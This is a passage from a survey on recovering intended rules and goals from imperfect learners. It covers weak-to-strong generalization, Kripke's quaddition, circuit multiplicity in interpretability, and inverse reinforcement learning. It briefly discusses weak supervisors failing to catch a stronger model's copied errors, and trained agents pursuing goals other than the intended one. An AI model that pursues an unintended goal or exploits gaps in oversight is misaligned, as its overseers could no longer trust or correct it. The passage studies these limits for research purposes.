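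*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines how fast errors fall as data increase. A student's error cannot fall faster than that of an optimally tuned teacher. If a badly tuned teacher's error is mostly variance, meaning that it depends on which training examples the teacher received, the error of a student with the right size and regularization always falls faster than the teacher's. If the teacher's error is mostly bias, the student's error falls faster only in some settings.

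It also helps if the two models know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% after learning from a teacher that scores 70%, and considers complementary knowledge as an explanation. Its experiments cover 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on more than the teacher's accuracy. Differences between the models' internal features can also limit how much of a systematic error passes from teacher to student. In the model analysed in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the student learns fewer of the features behind a misleading correlation when it encodes them differently from its teacher.

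### Imitating the teacher's mistakes

A capable student can learn to predict its teacher's labels instead of the truth. With unlimited data, a student flexible enough to fit all the labels should copy the teacher exactly, just as the two-part code eventually includes a clause for a systematic error. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this with limited data. Their students often agreed with the teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

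How much the student improved on its labels depended heavily on the kind of error in them. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teachers could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers perfectly, and it improved on them very little. When the researchers instead used true labels with enough random flips to match the teachers' accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to one teacher's labels. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, which means it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

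In a more extreme test, every question included a sentence that revealed the teacher's answer. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging but may not apply to human teachers. Language models train on large amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to predict than a small model's mistakes.

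### Early stopping, confidence and filtering

Stopping training early can prevent some imitation. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the teacher's labels raised it by only about 5 points. In reward modelling, even the ideal stopping point added only about 5 points.

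Burns and colleagues had more success when they added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagrees with the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student agreed with the teacher less often, mostly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and the average PGR was still only 0.046 with the sentence that revealed the teacher's answer. The method is also risky because it strengthens the student's own errors as well as its correct beliefs.

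Several other remedies did little. Weight decay, which removed random label errors in Doshi and colleagues' addition networks, brought no significant improvement here. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when around 70–80% were. *Trust Functions* (2026) extends this filtering by using the teacher's hidden states to predict which of its labels are correct.

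For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, and to 30–40% when combined with ideal early stopping.

Later results are higher, with important qualifications. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a data set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then had nine AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, look for better methods, and the agents reached 0.97 after five days. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, combines this estimate with the strong model's own prediction to correct the labels, and trains the student on the corrected labels.

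The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which the researchers calculated from true labels. An analyst trying to recover an unknown rule could not select methods this way. Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on other tasks, and one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they applied the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training data, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

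### A child who signed more consistently than his parents

People can also learn to follow a rule better than their teachers do. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied a seven-year-old deaf boy they called Simon. He had learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his parents, who had learned it after age 15 and used it inconsistently.

The researchers compared how the family produced morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of signs. *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) reports that each parent produced verbs of motion correctly about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. *Adults regularize variation when linguistic cues suggest low input reliability* (Chen and Schuler, 2022) reports averages of 65% for the parents and 88% for Simon on movement morphemes. In the second set of figures, the error rate fell from 35% for the parents to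 12% for Simon, an information gain of about 3.

Simon matched children who had learned from native signers on most morphemes, but not all. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical study also called *When learners surpass their models*, note that he remained somewhat behind native signers in some respects.

They also show that a learner can improve on its source without any built-in preference for particular grammatical patterns. Their simulated learner divides L units between two competing forms and uses each form in proportion to its units. Whenever it observes one form, it moves a unit to that form from the other, if any are left. If the source uses the first form with probability ν, the learner eventually uses it with probability

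P = 1 + (1/L) · [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)], where λ = ν/(1 − ν)

With ten units, a source that is right 65% of the time produces a learner that is right 88% of the time, the same as Simon's score. But the learner strengthens whichever form is more common, so a source that is right 35% of the time produces a learner that is right only 12% of the time.

Laboratory experiments show the same strengthening. Newport describes an invented language in which one small word followed nouns 67% of the time and another 33%, with no pattern to which one appeared. Adults reproduced these proportions closely, while children aged five and six used the more common word about 90% of the time. The simulated learner with ten units also gives 90%.

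But children learned both words when each had its own predictable context. Chen and Schuler report that, with some exceptions, children regularize less when variation follows a pattern. For example, a seven-year-old called David dropped the final "t" in words such as "west" in the same contexts as his parents did. That pattern was part of their dialect, not an error, but a child who learns such patterns would probably learn a patterned error too.

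## When several rules fit the same imperfect learner

A deviation counts as an error only relative to the rule that the learner was supposed to follow. When David dropped the "t" in "west", he made an error by the standards of textbook English but spoke correctly by those of his parents' dialect. Similarly, no query to the learner that returned 0 for inputs from 500 to 509 could show whether its trainer wanted that exception. Philosophers have long argued about what could make one rule rather than another the right standard.

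### Addition and quaddition

Saul Kripke posed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic replies that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition:

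x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

| Problem | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Addition and quaddition agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so even a complete record of her past sums fits both. A record that included larger numbers would rule out this version of quaddition, but not a version with a high enough cutoff.

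The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets her consult every fact about her mind and behaviour, and asks which of them makes it true that she meant addition. He doesn't dispute arithmetic or her memory. But remembering an instruction doesn't answer his question. Suppose she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant something that differs from counting for large heaps.

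An analyst trying to recover f* is in a slightly better position, because facts about the labels and the trainer are relevant too.

### Dispositions include mistakes

One answer to the sceptic is that to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum, even for problems that nobody has asked yet. Kripke mainly objects that a person's dispositions are finite, that they concern what she would answer rather than what she should, and that they include her mistakes. The last objection matters most for recovering an intended rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions define what she means by "plus", then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct.

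A trained network's dispositions are much easier to study than a person's, because anyone can run the network on new inputs. But a complete list of its answers is the learned rule, f̂. If we use that list to define the intended rule, f*, the two rules are identical and none of the network's answers can count as errors. The same problem arises for agents, where an impossibility result shows that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goal from its mistakes in pursuing it.

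### Replies to the sceptic, tried on networks

Philosophers developed most of their replies with human speakers in mind, so applying them to networks is largely extrapolation. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) is an exception because it applies Kripke's argument directly to language models.

Some philosophers still explain what a person means by her dispositions to answer, but they idealize those dispositions. Jared Warren counts only the answers a person gives in normal situations, when she is not drunk or exhausted, and requires the share of answers other than the sum to shrink towards zero as she answers more problems. His critics object that someone could meet this condition while meaning another function and making mistakes in computing it. To exclude that case, the definition of a normal situation would have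 to mention that she means addition, which is the fact it was supposed to explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes a related dilemma for very large numbers. Nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would answer, and stipulating that she would carry out her intention assumes that she already has a definite one.

An analyst can actually carry out some idealizations on a network. For example, clustering a recurrent network's hidden states removes the drift that builds up over long strings. But removing drift from the model that counted brackets instead of checking their nesting would only produce a cleaner counting rule. To treat the counting as interference, the analyst would already have to know that the trainer wanted nesting.

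Barman and colleagues doubt that we can infer anything about one range of inputs from dispositions formed on another. Their models added almost perfectly up to the longest numbers in their training data and collapsed beyond that length. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range but never removed the collapse. Even with a digit-by-digit procedure in the prompt, Qwen3-32B, a model well behind the current frontier, fell from 90% accuracy on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. These results show that f̂ is not addition over the whole range, but they do not make f* uncertain, since the researchers plainly wanted addition. Someone who had only the models, however, would see something very like quaddition.

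David Lewis appealed to simplicity, or more exactly to naturalness. He argued that addition is the more eligible thing to intend because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while quadding means doing something different. Paul Boghossian replied that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean without inferring it from the simplest account of their past behaviour. The second objection matters little for an analyst, who studies the learner from outside and has to infer the rule anyway. An analyst who relies on simplicity can still pick the wrong rule, because some people do intend rules shaped like quaddition. For example, a car park may charge by the hour up to a limit and a flat daily rate beyond it.

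Another reply appeals to the network's history. Ruth Millikan and others hold that what a state represents depends on the function for which selection or learning produced it. A network's history is unusually well documented. Training adjusted its weights to match the labels, so by this standard an answer that contradicts a correct training label is an error even if the network gives it every time. The standard fails when the labels are wrong. Doshi and colleagues' regularized network returned true sums for examples with corrupted labels, and the training objective counted those answers as errors. The network's history also doesn't determine which rule it learned when two rules fit the training data equally well, as they did for the bracket sequences. If the program that generated the labels still exists, it settles which rule was intended.

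Kripke answers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about an individual determines which rule that person follows. Other people are entitled to say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct him when he strays. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker faces this correction continually, while a model at test time is only scored against a benchmark, which records past judgments about a fixed set of cases. An analyst who can still reach the trainer can restore some of this correction by asking about new cases, but each reply settles only one case, and annotators who share a bias will approve the errors it causes.

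### One network, thousands of explanations

Even a full account of a network's mechanism doesn't determine which part belongs to the intended rule. Suppose one part of a network adds two numbers, and another part replaces the sum with 5 whenever an input is 57 or more. One analyst could call this quaddition and another could call it addition with a faulty override, though they would agree about every weight. There may also be no single account of the mechanism.

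A 2025 blog post, *Paper Spotlight*, gives a small example, a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two of its three hidden neurons copy the inputs, and the third is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output neuron adds the first two, subtracts twice the third, and outputs 1 if the result is above one half.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | "Only the first", "only the second" | "Not both", "at least one" | Output |
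|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both middle columns are simple sums and differences of the hidden neurons. The output neuron is exactly an OR gate on the first pair of signals and also exactly an AND gate on the second pair.

The post illustrates a systematic study by Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network to compute XOR, using only two hidden layers of three neurons each so that they could check every part. They found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then assigned each neuron in these circuits the logic gates that were consistent with its activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 complete assignments on average, for a total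 of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked that the network's output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas, and both passed with perfect scores. There were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

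As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of formulas that passed, so imperfect learning was not the main reason there were so many.

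Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. They could set stricter criteria and require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything it leaves out. Or they could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question why one extra neuron should rule out a quite different explanation. They also acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions.

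Having several perfect circuits does not hinder recovery of the rule. Each gives the right answer on all four inputs, so an analyst who picks any of them will state XOR as the rule. The problem arises when competing rules agree on every input tested so far but differ on others where the rule will matter, as addition and quaddition do.

### Larger models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found multiplicity in language models that seems harmless. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as if each were specialized. But the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.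 The same tests did show a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules, so the tests can apparently detect real specialization.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An analyst therefore has to test alternative circuits on each other's inputs before treating them as equivalent.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons. One question required the model to get from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, "Scar". Overwriting the 12 neurons with their activity on a question about the hero changed the answer to "Simba". Across three models, overwriting the full group changed the answers to 28 such questions. For 17 of them, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. These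 17 included 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had been less sure of its answer, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, explanations may be least likely to be unique on the questions a learner is most likely to get wrong.

Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without containing the relevant information. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from a different question also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that they stored facts about particular cities.

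There is also a theoretical reason to distrust a successful match between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Most studies allow only linear translations. That restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, and without it a match is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

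### When only one rule remains

Restricting the hypothesis class can remove harmful alternatives. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) takes up Kripke's puzzle for functions that turn one list into another. It considers functions for which changing the values of elements before applying the function gives the same result as changing them afterwards, and the same is true of deleting elements. One example with two elements then determines such a function's output for every list.

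Suppose the analyst knows that [2, 3] becomes [3, 2] and wants the output for [2, 4, 3]. Deleting the 4 leaves the known example, so 3 must come before 2 in the output. Deleting the 3 leaves [2, 4], which by the first condition must become [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2. Deleting the 2 likewise shows that 3 comes before 4. The output is therefore [3, 4, 2], and the same argument shows that the function reverses lists of any length.

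This can correct a learner that works only on short lists. If each element appears exactly once in the output, the only two functions that meet both conditions are reversing the list and leaving it unchanged. An analyst could test the learner on many two-element lists, take the majority answer, and ignore its failures on long lists. If the learner is wrong on most short lists, this method picks the wrong function for every length. Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could also question the two conditions themselves.

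*Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) proves a comparable result for laws of nature. It covers differential equations in which a quantity's rate of change depends on time and on the quantity itself. The method searches formulas built from fractions of polynomials and chosen functions such as sines. If these formulas can express a suitable law, and the measurements approach being complete and noise-free, the method recovers a law that fits, with a preference for sparse formulas. Guaranteeing that this is the true law also requires identifiability, meaning that only one law fits.

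Even perfect measurements can fit more than one law. If u = e^t, its rate of change is also e^t, so "the rate equals u" and "the rate equals e^t" both fit exactly at every moment. Measuring the same run more carefully will never distinguish them, but a second run with a different starting value can. If u starts at 2 instead of 1, the first law predicts u = 5.44 at t = 1 and the second predicts 3.72.

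An analyst who measures a trained model instead of the physical system can at best use the theorem to recover the law that the model follows, including the model's systematic errors.

### Several formulas for the same data

In practice, several formulas often fit the same data about equally well. Cox, Grundler and Li (2026), in *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, used PySR to find formulas that link the properties of nuclear matter to how protons stream out of simulated collisions. Separate runs on the same data often gave formulas with different structures and similar accuracy. On one data set, the formulas from five runs explained between 80% and 99% of the variation.

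Cox and colleagues chose among the results of 25 runs. They rejected formulas that divide by zero within the range of the data, then preferred accurate formulas and, among those, simpler ones. If formulas of similar accuracy and complexity gave noticeably different predictions, they took the one closest to the output of a neural network trained on the same data. If several formulas were still about equally good, they preferred those that recurred more consistently across runs. Comparing formulas with the network is reasonable for prediction, since the networks were generally more accurate and more consistent from run to run. But it is risky for recovering f*, because it favours whichever formula better reproduces the network's systematic errors.

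One of their formulas shows how harmful multiplicity can arise. It was meant to infer a property of nuclear matter from two measurements of the proton flow, but it uses only one. The two measurements were strongly anticorrelated in the simulations, so the second added little. A formula based on the other measurement might have fitted nearly as well. The two formulas would disagree about any collision that did not follow this correlation, and the data contained few or no such collisions.

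### Evidence that separates the rules

The most direct evidence is a trusted answer to a case where the rules disagree, which can come from the trainer, the original specification or a new experiment. Very few answers may be enough if the analyst knows what form the rival rules take. Suppose every rival to addition matches it up to some cutoff and then always gives 5, and nobody will use numbers above a million. If the trainer confirms that a million plus a million is two million, that rules out every rival that would fail on numbers people will use. Rivals that deviate only in a narrow middle range would survive this test, so the analyst would need trusted answers from that range as well.

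If the analyst has the training data but no trusted answers, they can retrain the network on part of the data. Suppose the network adds correctly up to 57, where the training data also stop. The analyst trains a second network on numbers below 40. If that network breaks down at 40, the breakdown follows the edge of the data, and the cutoff at 57 is probably an artefact of training. Barman and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since each of their models collapsed just beyond its own training range. If the training data instead contain many labels of 5 for larger numbers, retraining will reproduce the cutoff, and the analyst needs to find out why those labels are there. The trainer probably meant them if the aim was a tariff for a car park, but if the aim was a calculator, the labelling program probably had a fault.

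## Inferring a goal from an agent that makes mistakes

A goal is harder to check than a sum or a label, which an analyst can compare directly with the right answer. An analyst can only infer a goal from what the agent does, and an agent that makes mistakes often does things that don't serve its goal. Researchers usually write the goal as a reward function, which scores the situations (called states) an agent can be in, or the actions it takes in them. They describe the agent's behaviour as a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

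Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy or from records of behaviour. In this section, f* is the intended reward function, f̂ is the agent's policy, and g is the reward function that the analyst infers. To test g, researchers often train a new agent to maximize it and then score that agent with f*.

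The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem of inferring a reward function from a policy ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert can use any reward function that helps, but someone who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve needs the true one.

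### A model of noisy choice

To infer a goal from imperfect behaviour, the analyst has to assume something about how the agent turns its goal into actions. A common assumption that allows for mistakes is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

P(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. Suppose option A is worth 1 more than option B. With β = 1, the agent picks A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With β = 3 it picks A 95% of the time, and with β = 0 it picks at random.

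An analyst who sees the agent pick A in 73 of 100 trials can use the formula to infer the difference in value between the options. If β = 1, the difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. A new agent that maximizes the inferred reward picks A every time, so it avoids the first agent's mistakes. This works because the mistakes are random, as with a majority vote.

The mistakes even provide information. An agent that never errs always picks the best of three options, so its choices don't show how the other two compare. If the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the agent picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so the analyst can rank all three. More generally, if the noise model is correct and the analyst knows the whole policy, the inferred reward function ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true one.

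### The same behaviour from the opposite goal

Now suppose that a second agent values B at 1 more than A but tends to choose the option it values less, with β = −1. It also picks A 73% of the time. To help these agents, we should give A to the first and B to the second, but we couldn't tell from any record of their choices which agent is which.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a planner. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Further observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows what the agent would do in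 every state. Kripke's sceptic raises the same problem about meanings instead of goals.

Whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake. For instance, if a person prefers one of two options and the assistant has no idea which, it can do no better than toss a coin.

A simplicity prior is the usual remedy when too many explanations fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function together. They found three absurd explanations that are almost as short as any explanation can be.

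| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and follow the policy | Zero for everything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |

Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour together produce the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Each pair in the table is only a few instructions longer than the policy, so it is close to the minimum length. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude these pairs. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar length that reverses both the agent's goal and the way the agent pursues it.

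In the last, less formal part of their argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what goals are likely or what counts as rational, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

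### Replies to the theorem

One objection to the conjecture is that if a person's behaviour comes from pursuing certain goals with certain biases, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain exactly those goals and biases. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include that program. The evidence from chocolate and wine shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour. This objection seems right, but the simplicity prior still can't reliably distinguish the sensible explanation from the reversed one. "Take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally long instructions, and so are "plus 1 for winning" and "minus 1 for winning". Any small difference in length would depend on the programming language.

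Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics, where one could put the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty. But physicists can vary the starting conditions and see whether the same laws hold. The corresponding experiment on an agent would be to change its goal and watch how its behaviour changes. This is seldom possible with people, but it is possible with trained agents if the analyst can repeat the training.

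People also say what they want. Someone who watches television and says she would rather be exercising seems to be telling us which part of her behaviour is a mistake. But speech is also behaviour, and her behaviour cannot prove that she is sincere and knows what she wants. The analyst has to assume this, though the assumption is mild.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice holds a poker hand that Bob can beat only with four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Reading her program could settle the question. If she wants money, it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour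 and calls if it is below one half. The reader still has to know that a variable stands for "chance of winning", which is much harder to establish in a brain or a neural network.

Training changes an agent in ways that increase its reward, so a trained agent with β = −1 would be a very odd result. The analyst can therefore usually assume that a trained agent does better than chance on its training task. This assumption rests on the training procedure rather than the agent's behaviour, and it excludes the reversed explanation. It does not exclude an agent that learned to pursue something else that happened to earn reward in training.

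### Building known biases into the model

People's mistakes often follow a pattern, and the noise model then gives the wrong estimate of their goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) keeps the formula for noisy choice but adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is worth $100 and the $110 is worth only $55, so the agent takes the $100.

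In their example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats a donut instead. If she had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to a branch closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she set out for the cafe without foreseeing the temptation. Beth, who has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

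Evans and colleagues then gave their model three trips by one agent, which ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the cafe, and a higher probability if they assumed in advance that large random errors were less likely. When they showed 120 people similar behaviour by an agent that had already gone to the cafe twice, the people also rated explanations involving temptation highest.

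This agreement shows that the model captures how people interpret each other, but it doesn't refute the theorem. In the model, the plan made in advance is the real preference and the donut is the lapse. The opposite assumption could also fit the same three trips.

A bias the analyst knows about can even make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more.

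### Learning the biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

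Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six of the agents were an optimal one, two with hyperbolic discounting, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network designed to imitate planning stood in for the agent's planner, and the researchers tried two ways of training it:

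1. Train the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, so that it learns how the agent plans. Then keep the planner fixed and infer the rewards in 1,000 other mazes.
2. Start with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the planner and the rewards together until they match the behaviour.

The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner collected when it used the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal agent's actions in mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

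| Method | Reward, average of 12 agents | Reward, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assuming noisy choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
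| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that started from scratch predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing of the goal, as expected from the theorem. The exact formula had the lowest prediction score, partly because a maze often has several equally good moves, yet it recovered the optimal agent's goal almost perfectly. Fidelity is therefore an especially poor guide to recovery when the intended rule is a goal.

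Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from the networks' imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for the agents without noise, where the exact formula beat both learned planners even when the agent was biased. But for the noisy version of the optimal agent, the exact formula collected only 8.7% of the reward, while the learned planners collected over 90%. An exact formula with the right noise level might well have beaten both learned planners.

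The first method seems well suited to trained agents. An analyst who can repeat the training procedure could train new agents on known reward functions, learn how they typically fall short, and use this to interpret the agent whose goal is unknown. The analyst would have to assume, as Shah and colleagues did, that the agents plan the same way on similar tasks.

### How wrong the model of mistakes may be

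No model of an agent's mistakes is exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate addressed this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They treat two reward functions as equivalent if both rank all possible policies in the same order, and prove that this happens only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

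- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward (these terms cancel along any path, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the start)
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward

Suppose a model infers a reward function equivalent to the agent's own whenever its assumptions are true. If they are false, it still does so if and only if the agent behaves as the model would predict for some equivalent reward function. For example, an analyst who assumes β = 1 when the true value is 3 infers rewards three times too large, which changes no decision. If the true value is −1, a single choice looks like the choice of an agent with the opposite goal, and the inference fails.

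Less obvious errors also matter. Suppose an agent chooses carefully when buying a house (β = 3) and carelessly when buying a car (β = 1), and the better option is worth 1 more in both cases. It picks the better house 95% of the time and the better car 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 1 for both identifies the better house and the better car, but infers that the choice of house matters three times as much as the choice of car. A machine that optimized the inferred reward would give up the better car for a much smaller improvement in the house.

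In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way. This can happen when a choice is nearly even. If A is worth 0.04 more than B and β = 1, the agent should pick A 51% of the time. If some habit lowers this to 49%, the analyst infers the opposite preference, which is the largest error possible on this scale. The difference in value need not be small, because a difference of 1 with β = 0.04 also gives 51%.

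These results concern the worst case, and improving the model is still worthwhile. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Learning from ranked attempts

Knowing which attempts were better can replace a detailed model of the mistakes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which has three steps:

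1. Collect several attempts at a task and rank them from worst to best.
2. Train a network to assign a reward to each state so that the better attempt in each pair gets the higher total.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to maximize the learned reward.

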